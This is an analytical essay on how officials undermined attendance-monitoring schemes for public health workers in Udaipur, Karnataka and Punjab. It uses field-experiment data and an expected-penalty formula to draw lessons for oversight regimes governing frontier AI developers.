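# What subverted monitoring technology in development programmes teaches about AI oversight regimes

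## How monitoring is supposed to change behaviour

Governments and charities in many poorer countries have installed time clocks, fingerprint readers and cameras to check whether public workers turn up and do their jobs. Economists have tested a number of these schemes in field experiments in India, Pakistan and elsewhere. The devices often gave better information than earlier paper registers, but in several schemes workers' conduct barely changed, or it improved for some months and then slid back. These failures are worth studying closely because the testing and reporting arrangements that governments and AI companies are now setting up for advanced AI systems have much in common with the older schemes.

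Devices that accurately record what people do often fail to change their behaviour, and much of the reason seems to be what happens to the record afterwards. The device is one part of an *oversight regime*, the whole arrangement by which people measure conduct, report it, check the reports and penalise breaches.

### The principal, the agent and the office in between

Economists usually approach monitoring through the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer or a government, hires an agent to do a job but can't watch the agent, who has other uses for the day. A nurse on a fixed salary earns the same whether she spends Tuesday morning in the clinic or at home. The textbook remedy is to make absences more likely to be discovered and to penalise the agent when they are. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated crime in much the same way. The public decides how much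 to spend on police and courts, which helps to set the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it also decides the size and form of the punishment. On this view, a time clock on a clinic wall is a very cheap way to raise the chance of catching an absent nurse.

The model has a known weakness even with only two parties. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) studied fingerprint readers in government clinics in the Indian state of Karnataka. In *The devil is in the details*, they point out that good results usually depend on several tasks, while a device tends to monitor only one. A nurse who resents the reader may come in on time and then take less trouble with patients. But their larger complaint is that such models "often have very little to say about the principal". In a real government, the principal is several bodies with different wishes. The *sponsor* ordered the regime and wants its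 results. The *implementing organisation* runs it day to day, and may be a different body that has to keep its own staff happy.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed how a monitor placed between an owner and a worker can fail. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. So the owner hires an engineer to test a sample and report the number of faults. If the engineer earns a flat salary and has no private dealings with the worker, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner knows as much as if the owner had done the testing. But if the two can make side deals, the engineer can understate the faults and share the worker's gain, and in this extreme case the engineer becomes useless to the owner. The side payment need not be money, and Tirole thinks it usually isn't. He cites the French sociologist Crozier,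 who found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that managers had great trouble getting information out of them. Tirole's remedy is to tie the engineer's pay to something else that tracks the true quality of the parts, if the owner can observe it.

An implementing organisation can also undermine a monitoring regime openly and for respectable reasons, which is probably more common than collusion of this kind. Karnataka's health officials feared that strict enforcement would drive doctors away, because many posts were vacant and a growing private sector was competing for the same people. The local officers who supervised the clinics told Dhaliwal and Hanna's team that they expected a doctor to be present about 16 days a month, although the job formally required attendance every day. These officers approved doctors' excuses even though state officials could easily see them, so a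 better sensor would not have resolved the disagreement over how strictly to enforce attendance.

### From a missed day to a lost day's pay

Several steps have to happen before an absence has consequences for anyone. The table lists them and who controlled each one in the Karnataka clinics that Dhaliwal and Hanna studied.

| Step | What has to happen | Who controlled it in Karnataka |
|---|---|---|
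| Recording | The device registers who came and when | A clinic employee, typically the pharmacist or laboratory technician, looked after the reader |
| Exemption | An official excuses the absence, or declines to | The clinic's doctor up to a monthly limit (the doctor's own absences included); the sub-district health officer beyond it |
| Passing on | The record reaches someone with the power to act | A designated clinic employee sent the data to the state office by phone each day |
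| Penalty | Someone deducts leave or pay | The sub-district officer; for the more valuable kind of leave, two further state offices as well |
| Checking | Someone tests whether the record was true | Local officials and elected bodies, on infrequent surprise visits |

The sponsor bought the readers and received the data. The people being monitored, or their immediate managers, were responsible for nearly everything else. Other schemes divide the work differently. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a programme for nurses in Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, in which a charity ran the time clocks but the local health administration verified the nurses' excuses and paid their salaries.

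Because a breach has to get through each step in turn, the chances multiply:

**expected penalty = P(breach recorded) × P(not exempted) × P(passed on) × P(penalty applied) × size of penalty**

P stands for probability, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. Checking has no term of its own but mostly affects the first, because a worker who can get a false record accepted lowers the chance that the breach appears at all. An independent, unannounced second measurement, or *backcheck*, raises that chance again and can also catch a false excuse.

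Suppose each of the four steps works nine times in ten. The product of the four probabilities is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the fine is 100 rupees and a free day is worth 40 rupees to the worker, the expected fine is 66 rupees and going to work is the better deal. Now suppose officials excuse all but 5% of recorded absences. The product falls to about 0.04 and the expected fine to about 4 rupees. A flawless sensor hardly helps, because the product can't be larger than its smallest term. Raising the probability of recording from 0.9 to 1.0 only raises the product from 0.036 to 0.041.

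The same arithmetic shows how much a new device adds. Suppose a device that catches every absence replaces a paper register that catches half. If the other three steps each have a probability of 0.9, the overall chance of a penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.73. If one of those three is only 0.05, it rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The chance doubles in both cases, but in the second the increase is too small for a sensible worker to notice.

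Raising the fine may not restore the original expected penalty, because the terms are not independent of one another. In the example, the fine would need to be 18 times as large, and officials who won't dock one day's pay seem unlikely to dock eighteen.

Real chains can be weaker than the invented one. *Crime pays*, an article from the forestry research centre CIFOR, cites estimates by Anita Akella and Jim Cannon of Conservation International for ships carrying illegal timber from Papua, Indonesia. The police detect about 3% of the ships. Of those they catch, 80% never pay a fine, and the rest typically pay about $1,000. The expected fine is therefore 0.03 × 0.2 × $1,000, or $6 a voyage, against a profit of up to $100,000. If satellites let the police detect every ship, the expected fine would rise to $200.

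The formula's "size of penalty" has to include embarrassment, because people dislike a reputation for slacking even when it costs them no money. This may be why the Karnataka readers had some effect on nurses and other junior staff, although Dhaliwal and Hanna judged that the devices "did not change the probability of penalty if one was shirking". People also act on the penalty they expect, and a new clock may well alarm them until they have watched a few colleagues skip work and keep their pay. That would produce an early improvement followed by *decay*, the loss of a regime's effect while its rules stay in force.

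### How researchers tell whether a regime works

Comparing attendance before and after the device arrives is not enough to show its effect, because attendance also changes for other reasons. Researchers who made surprise visits to the Karnataka clinics found 40% of doctors present in July 2010 and 32% in May 2011. The state had not yet rolled out its readers, so the readers can't have caused the fall, but if they had been installed that winter, the fall would have looked like their effect.

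A *randomised experiment* deals with this by drawing lots. In Karnataka, researchers randomly chose 140 of 322 clinics to receive readers (the treatment group) and left the other 182 as they were (the control group). They made the draw separately within each of 29 sub-districts so that one group would not end up with all the remote clinics. Other events during the study, such as a harvest or a change of minister, should on average affect both groups alike, so the difference in attendance between the groups estimates the readers' effect. Luck can still produce a gap, so researchers calculate how large a gap luck alone would usually produce and call a result statistically significant when theirs is clearly larger. Detecting decay requires repeated measurement, which in Karnataka continued for seven rounds over more than a year.

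The device's records are a poor measure of how monitoring affects attendance, because the control group has no device and the records may be wrong. Dhaliwal and Hanna compared the fingerprint data with what their own visitors saw. In 43% of the visits where a staff member was present, the device had no fingerprint from that person for the whole day. In about 7% of the visits where the person was missing, it showed at least five and a half hours of attendance. Paper records are worse, because staff who came back after several days away signed for all the days they had missed.

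So researchers rely on random unannounced visits, in which an enumerator records who is present at treatment and control clinics alike. The visits are unannounced because staff tend to turn up for inspections they know about. In Karnataka the team also randomised the time of day, since a clinic that is fully staffed at eleven may be empty at three. In Udaipur the enumerators took a date-stamped photograph to prove they had made the visit. To test whether the visits themselves improved attendance, the Karnataka team visited half of the clinics only in every other round, and found no significant difference in attendance.

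A visit of this kind doesn't show whether an absent nurse is vaccinating children in the next village or asleep at home. This matters little for comparing two groups, so long as legitimate trips are equally common in both, but it is a much bigger problem for estimating how much absence there is.

### How often workers were absent

The absence rates that prompted these programmes are high almost everywhere researchers have looked. In the World Bank's *Service Delivery Indicators* surveys of schools, a team makes an announced visit, picks up to ten teachers at random from the staff list, and later returns unannounced to look for them. Teachers count as present if they are anywhere on the premises. Even by this generous test, *The Quality of Health and Education Systems Across Africa* (World Bank, 2021) puts absence from school at almost a quarter of teachers, and many of those who had come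 in were not in their classrooms when they should have been teaching.

Health workers are absent more often. *Human resource challenges in health systems* (Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) pooled surveys from ten African countries between 2013 and 2019, with unannounced checks on 35,896 health workers who should have been on duty. On average 34.7% were absent, from 13.8% in Tanzania to 53.8% in Kenya. The World Bank's volume gives an average of 43% for a different group of nine countries, so the two figures do not show a trend. In India, Banerjee and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys that found 43% absence in public health facilities. Karnataka's doctors were present on only 36% of visits before the readers were installed, yet they rarely took formal leave. Dhaliwal and Hanna calculate that a doctor who spent five days a month in the field and two on leave would still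 have been present 77% of the time.

Sheffel and colleagues found that only 3.9% of health workers were absent without authorisation, and no country exceeded 9%. The other absent workers were on leave, sick, at a training course, on outreach or away with some other permission. They conclude that absence is a feature of the health system and not a moral failure of the workers. That may be right, and it is a useful corrective to the idea that misconduct is widespread in clinics. But the figure can't show whether the authorised absences were justified, and a patient who finds the clinic closed is no better off because the absence was authorised. In Udaipur, surveyors who visited health posts weekly for over a year found them closed 56% of the time, and the nurse was on duty elsewhere nearby in only 12% of those cases. Udaipur is one district, so this can't settle what happened in Kenya or Togo,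 but it gives some reason to measure exemptions in their own right.

### The parts of an AI oversight regime

In AI, the conduct at issue is mostly that of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their oversight regime has four main parts. *Model evaluations* test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can help someone break into a computer network. They correspond to the fingerprint reader. A *safety framework* is a developer's published statement of which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and sometimes of who may waive them. *External evaluators* are bodies outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. They are roughly like the visitor who arrives at the clinic, except that they usually need the company to give them access. *Reporting laws* require developers to disclose certain plans,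 results or incidents to the public or to an authority, and may attach fines. Unlike a clinic, a developer often designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides on the exception before anyone outside has seen the record.

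## Exemptions: time clocks for nurses in Udaipur

In the Udaipur nurse programme, a charity kept the attendance records and the local health administration decided which absences to excuse. For about six months, the monitored nurses came to work far more often than their unmonitored colleagues. Their attendance then fell to the same level as their colleagues', although the clocks, rules and fines officially remained in place.

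### How the programme worked

The nurses staff small village health posts called sub-centres, where they give first aid, antenatal care and treatment for malaria. A sub-centre should be open six hours a day, six days a week. The charity Seva Mandir had already halved teachers' absence in its own schools, and in 2004 it began negotiating with the government to try something similar with nurses.

The talks led to two experiments. The first was in sub-centres that had one nurse in a permanent post and a second on a yearly contract. Of these, 16 were randomly assigned to have Seva Mandir monitor the second nurse three days a week, and 12 were controls. The second experiment was in sub-centres with only one nurse. In January 2006 the district administration ordered all nurses to be at their sub-centres every Monday and ruled out meetings and field visits on that day. Seva Mandir then monitored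 Mondays at 33 randomly chosen one-nurse centres, while another 39 had the same Monday duty but no clock. Together the experiments covered 128 nurses, according to Banerjee and colleagues' entry in the trial registry.

The clock stamped the date and time. Seva Mandir locked it in a case, protected it with a password and fixed the register to the wall. The nurse had to sign and stamp the register three times a day, at 9 a.m., between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m., a routine meant to prevent anyone else from doing it for her. At the start of each month Seva Mandir's staff collected the registers and counted the absences. By the fifteenth they sent a summary to the district's chief medical health officer. The absence log went to the primary health centre, the larger clinic that supervised the nurse and had to make any deduction from her pay.

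The chief medical health officer announced the penalties in February 2006. A nurse who was absent on more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for every absence recorded that month. If she did it in a second month, she faced suspension from government service. The standard was lenient, since a nurse could miss half of her monitored days every month without losing pay.

Two kinds of missing stamp did not count as absence. If the machine broke, the nurse had to call Seva Mandir's office within 24 hours, and the days until it was repaired were recorded separately. If she was away on government business, such as a meeting, a survey or immunisation work, she wrote this in the register and the day became an exempt day, which counted as presence. Her supervisors at the primary health centre had to verify the claim. Seva Mandir couldn't check it, because only the health administration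 knew where it had sent its nurses.

### Six good months

Banerjee and colleagues measured attendance through unannounced visits. In one-nurse centres, their field officers found the nurse present on 59% of Monday visits to monitored centres and 30% of those to control centres between May and October 2006. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups.

The table gives the gap between monitored and control nurses in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, and a gap usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The gaps differ a little from the simple differences between the two groups because they come from a regression that adjusts for the day of the visit.

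| Nurses and days | May–Oct 2006 | Nov 2006–June 2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-nurse centres, Mondays | 27.9 (14.8) | 2.9 (10.5) | 14.7 (7.3) |
| One-nurse centres, all days | 24.3 (9.3) | 7.3 (4.7) | 10.4 (4.9) |
| Two-nurse centres, second nurse, all days | 10.1 (9.1) | 13.3 (6.9) | 13.7 (6.6) |

The early Monday gap is large but less certain than the paper's text suggests. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as significant at the 5% level, but it is 1.9 times its standard error, which falls just short of that threshold. The 30% figure for control centres is also based on few visits. Field officers didn't visit any control centres until 1 September 2006 and made very few visits that month, so the figure mostly describes October. Over the whole experiment, they made 71 Monday visits to control centres and 194 to monitored ones.

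The comparison for all days is more reliable, partly because it uses many more visits. It also shows that nurses did not simply move their absences from Mondays to other days. In the first period, nurses in monitored one-nurse centres were 23 percentage points more likely than control nurses to be present on days when they did not have to stamp.

The averages for the two periods can't establish on their own that the effect decayed. Monitored nurses' Monday attendance fell by 16 points between the periods, but control nurses' attendance rose by 13, which accounts for nearly half of the narrowing. The gap shrank by 25 points, with a standard error of about 18 if the two estimates were independent. The monthly figures are stronger evidence of decay. Monitored nurses were present on 60% of Mondays in October 2006 but only about 25% by July 2007, when control nurses were present on about 35%.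 *Improving Healthcare Delivery in India* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2021), a later account with data for the full length of the programme, reports that the effect had gone after six months and in some cases turned negative.

The two-nurse centres followed a different path. There the gap grew slightly between the first period and the second, even though the monitored nurses were coming less and less. Their attendance on monitored days fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007. But attendance among the control nurses fell too, from 40% at the start to 20% in January 2007, before it recovered to just above 30% and the gap closed. Season probably explains part of this swing. Someone who watched only the gap would have thought for some months that the programme was improving. (The paper also splits this group's monitored days by period, but those figures look misprinted, as they count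 more visits in the first six months than in the whole experiment.)

### Broken machines and exempt days

The clocks' records are the best evidence of what happened. In February 2006 the second nurses stamped in for a full day on about 50% of monitored days and for half a day on about 5%. The register listed them as absent on almost 20%, on casual leave on 5% and exempt on about 17%, and it listed a machine problem on about 3%. Over the following months they stamped in on fewer days, which matches what the surprise visits found. Recorded absence did not rise, however, because more days were recorded as exempt or as machine problems.

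The development economist Lant Pritchett has used the case in a lecture on weak states. His slides, *The Folk and the Formula* (Pritchett 2012), compare the official records for February 2006 and April 2007. Recorded absence and presence both fell, while exemptions rose. The published text, *Folk and the Formula* (Pritchett 2013), adds that after eighteen months about a third of the nurses were at their clinics on the designated days, while the official records showed absences on only about 5% of days. If both figures are right, the nurse was neither at work nor officially absent on roughly six monitored days in ten.

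Some of those days came from broken machines, which nurses could bring about without anyone's help. A nurse whose machine had failed didn't have to stamp until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced it, and she could delay that by not being at the sub-centre to meet its staff. The charity began to find machines that looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, which nurses had openly told its staff they would do. Staff also took longer and longer to find a nurse after she reported a fault. In September 2007 a new rule required nurses to hand in a broken machine at a nearby Seva Mandir office and collect it within three days. The rule was sensible, but it came after the programme's effect had disappeared and could not reduce the number of exempt days.

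An exempt day required a supervisor to approve it, or at least not object. Banerjee and colleagues tried to find out whether the nurses had more official duties than before. They asked the health administration for its own list of exempt days, but officials at the primary health centres would not share theirs. The researchers did confirm that the number of official meetings had not increased. The additional exempt days were for field activities such as "surveys" and "immunization work", where nobody could check whether the nurse had done anything. Excuses that the head of the district health administration had earlier ruled out also reappeared in the registers, including "case mobilization", a euphemism for encouraging people to get sterilised.

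The same thing happened on Mondays in the one-nurse centres, which is hard to explain innocently because the district had cleared Mondays of meetings and field work. Either the supervisors were handing out excuses, or the nurses were inventing them and the supervisors were letting them pass. Banerjee and colleagues call these possibilities essentially equivalent. Both have the same effect on the fine, but the first requires an official willing to help, while the second requires only one who doesn't check the excuses.

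### How few exemptions it took

The penalty rule made exemptions unusually powerful. Suppose a nurse has M monitored days in a month, attends P of them and has E exempt days. Her recorded absences are M − P − E, ignoring leave and broken machines. She is fined only if they exceed half of M, so she is safe whenever

**P + E ≥ M / 2**

Each exempt day therefore replaces one day of work. A nurse in a one-nurse centre usually has four monitored Mondays a month, while a nurse monitored three days a week has about 13 monitored days. The table shows how many days each must attend to avoid a fine.

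| Exempt days in the month | Days she must attend out of 4 | Days she must attend out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

In a month with four Mondays, a nurse who never comes to work cannot be fined if two of those days are exempt, because her two recorded absences are exactly half of the four days and a fine requires more than half. In a month with five Mondays, she needs three exempt days. With 13 monitored days she needs seven, which leaves six absences, or 46%.

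A nurse who comes occasionally needs far fewer exempt days. Someone who attends four days out of 13, or about 30%, is safe with three. In February 2006, exempt days already made up about 17% of monitored days, or a little over two in 13. So if supervisors had allowed about one more excuse a month than at the beginning, a typical nurse could have let her attendance fall to the level the researchers found at the end.

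The rule also deducted nothing for six absences out of 13, but seven days' pay for seven. A supervisor who excused the seventh absence therefore saved the nurse a week's wages, and in a second bad month perhaps saved her from suspension. This gave nurses near the threshold a very strong reason to plead, and it made a refusal look harsh. If the rule had deducted one day's pay for each unexcused absence, each excuse would have saved only one day's pay, and a supervisor would have needed to sign 13 of them to protect a nurse who never came. A determined supervisor could still have done so, but it would have been much harder to pass off as routine.

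### Why officials let the nurses off

Banerjee and colleagues explain the collapse by who wanted the scheme and who had to live with it. The idea came from the collector, the head of the district administration, who sponsored the scheme but did not run it. The chief medical health officer and the doctors at the primary health centres probably couldn't refuse the collector, but they were also the people whom the nurses pressed to get rid of the scheme. Asking openly to cancel it would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to come to work only half of the time. It was easier to let the exempt days accumulate, since the officials would then have obeyed their orders on paper and the collector would have no grounds for disciplining anyone. Meanwhile, Seva Mandir went on collecting registers that no longer had any consequences.

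This explanation fits the facts well, but it is inferred from the records, and no official is quoted confirming it. The paper's abstract says that the administration "appears to have undermined" the scheme, while its introduction says "deliberately undermined". By 2021 Banerjee and Duflo were offering the same account as "one possibility".

Duflo (2011), a co-author of the paper, argues in *Policies, Politics* that programmes against poverty often fail through ideology, ignorance and inertia, and that observers are too quick to suspect sabotage by a particular group. This seems to fit only part of what happened in Udaipur. A doctor who signs whatever excuses arrive at the end of the month would be a fair example of inertia. But the chief medical health officer, who had announced the penalties and then received graphs from Seva Mandir showing the rise in exempt days, could hardly plead ignorance.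 Inertia also doesn't explain very well why the primary health centres refused to share their lists. Officials elsewhere have behaved in much the same way. Dhaliwal and Hanna found that officials in Karnataka approved doctors' excuses in full view of the state office.

J-PAL, the research network that Banerjee and Duflo co-founded, draws a stronger lesson from the experiment. Its summary, *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, concludes that supervisors will quickly undermine such schemes if they have "any discretion" over how the incentives apply. That goes further than the evidence, because every monitored nurse worked under the same exemption rule and the experiment didn't test what would happen with less discretion. A rule without exceptions would also have fined a nurse for attending a meeting to which her own supervisor had summoned her. It seems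 safer to conclude only that supervisors could excuse absences and nobody outside the health administration could check the reasons.

### Patients who did not complain

Officials might still have enforced the rule if patients had demanded it, and Banerjee and colleagues regard the lack of such pressure as the bigger puzzle. They explain it partly by local politics. Local governments had little power over the health administration, so villagers could put pressure on it only through their member of the state assembly, who represented many villages with many other demands. A village that cared about its nurse could achieve very little unless the others cared too.

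Hardly anyone used the sub-centres. Even in the first six months, when nurses were coming to work and the programme had announced this in the villages, the number of patients did not rise. An open sub-centre had on average fewer than one patient at any given moment, compared with two or three in 2002–2003. Families spent 7.3% of their monthly budget on health, but fewer than a quarter of their visits were to public facilities. This was despite the lower price: a visit to a sub-centre cost about 33 rupees, and a visit to an unqualified private practitioner about 105.

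Banerjee and Duflo describe a survey that asked people why they had never used a public health facility. Few of the 898 who answered mentioned closures or waiting, but over 250 said that government facilities gave no proper treatment. Many villagers also strongly distrusted the nurse, whom they suspected of being interested only in sterilising people, even without their consent. Those who ignored the improvement in attendance turned out to be right, because if they had given up their private practitioner when the clocks arrived, they would have been left with an empty sub-centre a few months later.

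Demand of this kind can change. In a later experiment, Seva Mandir ran monthly immunisation camps in 60 villages with staff it hired and paid according to attendance, and over 95% of the planned camps took place. In villages with only a reliable camp, 17% of children aged one to three were fully immunised after two years, compared with 5% in control villages. Where parents also received a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of plates at the end, the figure was 38%. Banerjee and Duflo hope that stronger demand would help to sustain better services. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether demand from patients would keep government nurses at their posts.

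Weak demand can't be the whole cause of decay either. Banerjee and colleagues mention in a footnote that Seva Mandir's monitoring of its own teachers was much more sustained, although enrolment and pupils' attendance did not rise there. In that case, the organisation that wanted teachers to come also paid them. Patients' complaints probably matter most where, as in Udaipur, the officials who control the penalties have little reason of their own to apply them.

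### The nurses' case

The nurses had some reason to resist. A nurse who obeyed the Monday rule could sit in a sub-centre all day and see hardly anybody, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that this would sap her motivation and make her feel justified in opposing the clock. Some of her duties outside the sub-centre were also real, since the job included surveys and immunisation work. In February 2006, early in the programme and before exemptions began to climb, about one monitored day in six was already exempt.

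Some of the additional exempt days may well have been honest too, since field officers didn't look for absent nurses outside their sub-centres on monitored days. But honest work could explain the whole increase only if the health administration had sent nurses out more and more often on the days it had agreed to keep them in, and had then declined to show the researchers its list.

One remedy that Banerjee and colleagues suggest is for the government to take sterilisation work away from the nurses. Some villagers might then trust the nurses enough to come, and the nurses could also no longer use "case mobilization" as an excuse.

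## Penalties: attendance data that clinics' managers did not use

In Udaipur, the health administration had to act on records from a charity's clocks, in a scheme it had not asked for. In Karnataka, the state's own health officials came up with the idea of using fingerprint readers. The readers gave them much better attendance data than the paper registers had, but the officials docked almost nobody's leave or pay. Attendance still rose somewhat among nurses and other junior staff, but not among doctors, whose absence had worried the state most.

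### A scheme of the state's own

The sponsor was Karnataka's National Rural Health Mission, the state's lead department for health services. It had identified the problem, developed the software, tried the equipment in a few clinics and raised the money before Dhaliwal and Hanna became involved. According to Dhaliwal, Hanna and Toole, the World Bank paid for the programme. The Mission planned to put readers in every clinic after a year's trial, and told the staff so.

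Each employee pressed a thumb to the reader on arriving and leaving. Senior officials worried that staff would resist anything that looked like an attendance check, so they had the attached phone also collect disease counts. The government never used the counts for planning. The disguise fooled few people, and one nurse called the device the "Punch-in and Punch-out machine".

The Mission wanted to enforce an old penalty by having officials count unexplained absences with the readers and subtract them from staff leave. Clinic staff received 15 days of casual leave a year, which expired if unused, and could accumulate up to 30 days of earned leave a year, which they could exchange for cash. A doctor who stayed home without recording leave therefore kept both the day's salary and the cash value of a day's leave. The state also promised certificates and honour rolls for the staff and clinics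 with the best attendance.

### More nurses in the morning

The table gives the share of staff whom enumerators found at control clinics between August 2011 and November 2012, and the estimated effect of the readers in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Staff | Present at control clinics | Effect of the readers |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 39.6% | 3.4 (1.4) |
| All medical staff | 37.3% | 5.5 (1.7) |
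| Doctors | 30.9% | 1.4 (2.6) |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | 7.3 (1.9) |
| At least one doctor or nurse | 57.3% | 1.1 (3.8) |

Medical staff as a whole were present 14.7% more often than at control clinics, and the nurses, technicians and pharmacists were present 18% more often. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports no increase in overall attendance, but that is true only of the doctors.

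Nearly all the gain came between nine and ten in the morning, when junior medical staff were 18 percentage points more likely to be at a monitored clinic than at a control clinic. Nurses told the researchers they had started taking earlier buses. Doctors were also 13 points more likely to be there in that hour, which Dhaliwal and Hanna report only in an appendix. From eleven until two the estimates for doctors were slightly negative, which is why their average hardly moved. Some doctors may have come in, given a fingerprint and left, but the midday estimates are too imprecise to show this.

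The last row of the table matters most to a patient who could be seen by either a doctor or a nurse. It shows that monitored clinics were no more likely than the others to have at least one of them present, so nurses seem to have worked their extra hours mostly when the doctor was there too. Dhaliwal and Hanna take this as a sign that nurses were avoiding embarrassment in front of their superior, since nobody was docking their leave.

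### Mothers and babies

The researchers also surveyed about 780 women who had recently given birth near the clinics. The share of babies weighing under 2,500 grams was 4.6 percentage points lower at monitored clinics than in the control areas, where it was 17.7%. That would be a reduction of about a quarter, which is large for a programme that mostly improved nurses' punctuality. But the estimate is 1.7 times its standard error, so it is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%, and it relies on weights that mothers reported. The paper's abstract states the improvement without this qualification.

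The gain in birth weight has a plausible mechanism. Women in the monitored areas were 10.6 percentage points more likely to get the recommended iron and folic acid tablets, and this estimate is firmer. However, Dhaliwal and Hanna note that the gain is larger than other studies have found from such tablets. Other improvements in care would have to explain the rest, though chance may also have contributed.

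Some of the changes were bad for patients. Women in the monitored areas paid more for their deliveries and knew of about 7% fewer of the state benefits they could claim after giving birth. They also received about 7% fewer, though that difference narrowly misses significance even at the 10% level. More of them gave birth in large hospitals and fewer at the local clinic, which frustrated the state's hope of making childbirth cheaper for the poor.

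Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the burden of monitoring by charging patients extra, keeping benefits meant for patients, or sending them to hospitals where the doctor had a private practice. They point out that costs rose about as much for women who gave birth at the clinic as for those who went elsewhere. This comparison is very imprecise, so it does not rule out the simpler explanation that hospital births cost more. Nurses may also have become better at identifying high-risk pregnancies and sent more of them to hospitals. But staff told women about their benefits less often, although they were supposed to do so, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

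### Where the data stopped

The fingerprint reader and its phone were both working on 66% of visits. When they weren't, the phone was usually missing or uncharged. Even so, the state's server held at least some fingerprints for 82% of the days that the researchers checked. But the clinic's doctor had received the previous month's attendance report from the state on only 53% of visits.

A deduction then required a long exchange of letters. The employee first received a notice asking for an explanation and could reply. The sub-district health officer could take the missing days from casual leave, but the clinic's doctor kept those records. To deduct days from earned leave, the officer had to send a second notice, wait for a second reply, and then ask the state's Director of Health and Family Welfare for approval. The Director forwarded the request to the Accountant General's office, in a different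 department. For anything beyond a deduction, the officer could only complain to superiors, and only the health department's headquarters could discipline a doctor. The same rules covered every civil servant in Karnataka, so the Mission could not simply shorten the procedure for its own clinics.

Hardly anyone began the penalty process. In the three months before the final survey, 7% of doctors at monitored clinics had issued a notice to any of their staff, compared with 9% at control clinics. Dhaliwal and Hanna write that the sub-district officers "never made any real efforts" to deduct unauthorised absences. They also report that on 47% of visits the clinic had updated its leave accounts from the state's report, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Those updates may have covered only leave that the staff had declared themselves.

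As in Udaipur, supervisors could also excuse an absence before it counted. Each month, a clinic's doctor could excuse up to five days for a doctor, two for a nurse and three for other staff. The state had repeatedly told sub-district officers to exceed these limits only rarely, but they did so almost whenever someone asked. The few requests they refused involved junior staff and obvious misconduct, such as absences of several weeks. When the researchers asked these officers to rank their clinics, the rankings were unrelated to attendance.

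Three times, the Mission's director called all the sub-district officers into a video conference and scolded them for their clinics' poor attendance. The officers apologised profusely and promised to follow up at once. Dhaliwal and Hanna compared the readers' daily records from before and after each conference and found no systematic rise in attendance. The readers missed many people who were present, but a real crackdown would probably have shown up in those records before anywhere else.

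### Why the state held back

At one of the first training sessions, a programme officer from state headquarters told clinic staff that she was reluctant to take away their leave or salaries if they ignored the rules. The staff had good reason to doubt the threat of penalties even before the readers had detected any violations.

The officials' main worry, that doctors would leave for private hospitals, was plausible. A fifth of the clinics had an unfilled doctor's post. Most of the medical students the researchers interviewed preferred the private sector for its pay and locations, while almost all the nursing students wanted government jobs, which paid nurses better and gave them more security. Nearly everyone told the researchers that government posts could compete for doctors only because of their flexible hours. J-PAL calls the lax attendance rules an "implicit perk". While designing the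 programme, the state raised the doctors' monthly allowance of exempt days from three to five.

Vacancies alone can't account for this leniency. More than a third of clinics lacked a pharmacist, a higher share than lacked a doctor, yet sub-district officers expected medical staff other than doctors to attend 23 or 24 days a month. An employee's options after leaving seem to have mattered more, as perhaps did a doctor's standing.

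The experiment partly supports the state's fears. Doctors and nurses at monitored clinics were less satisfied with their jobs in several respects, even though nobody was penalising them. New nurses, technicians and pharmacists avoided clinics with readers when they could choose a post, which left those clinics with about 3% fewer junior medical staff. This effect would probably have been smaller in a statewide programme, because nurses could not have avoided the readers by choosing another clinic. The study found no clear difference in how many doctors joined or left the clinics, but this is weak evidence about the effect of strict enforcement, which the doctors never experienced.

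### How the programme ended

The readers' effect on attendance stayed fairly constant for about ten months, then seemed to shrink in the last round of visits. By then the head of the Mission who had introduced the programme had left, and a quick succession of replacements did not make it a priority. The research team had also cut back its help with running the system. These changes came at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more, and the decline is small enough to be due to chance. But the gains overstate what the state could have achieved alone if they depended on a team of economists helping to run the system.

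When Dhaliwal and Hanna presented their results, senior officials decided to wind down the pilot and abandon the statewide plan. They cited an "inability and unwillingness at all political and bureaucratic levels" to enforce the penalties. J-PAL praises the decision as courageous and says it saved $604,000 on equipment alone.

Another J-PAL page, *Evaluating the Karnataka Integrated Medical Information and Disease Surveillance System (IMIDSS)*, makes the decision look less obvious. It reports that an innovation fund at USAID, the American aid agency, ranked the programme among its five most cost-effective investments, with an estimated $17 of social benefit for every dollar. The fund had helped to pay for the evaluation, so it was not a disinterested judge. Karnataka judged the readers mainly by whether doctors came to work. Someone who cared more about birth weight, and trusted the weak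 estimate, might have kept them.

### Smartphones for inspectors in Punjab

The Pakistani province of Punjab tried to improve clinic inspections by monitoring the inspectors. Each health inspector is responsible for about 21 rural clinics and should visit each of them monthly. Before the programme, fewer than a quarter of clinics had received the previous month's visit. Each district's senior health official relied on paper forms that inspectors filled in, and had little means of knowing whether they had visited the clinics.

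*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a phone app that replaced the forms. The app recorded the time and place of each inspection and required a photograph of the inspector with every employee marked as present. The results appeared immediately on an online dashboard for senior officials. An early draft of the paper, *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence* (2013), reports that several inspectors had asked for the staff to be in the photograph because they thought it might reduce the pressure they faced to falsify attendance.

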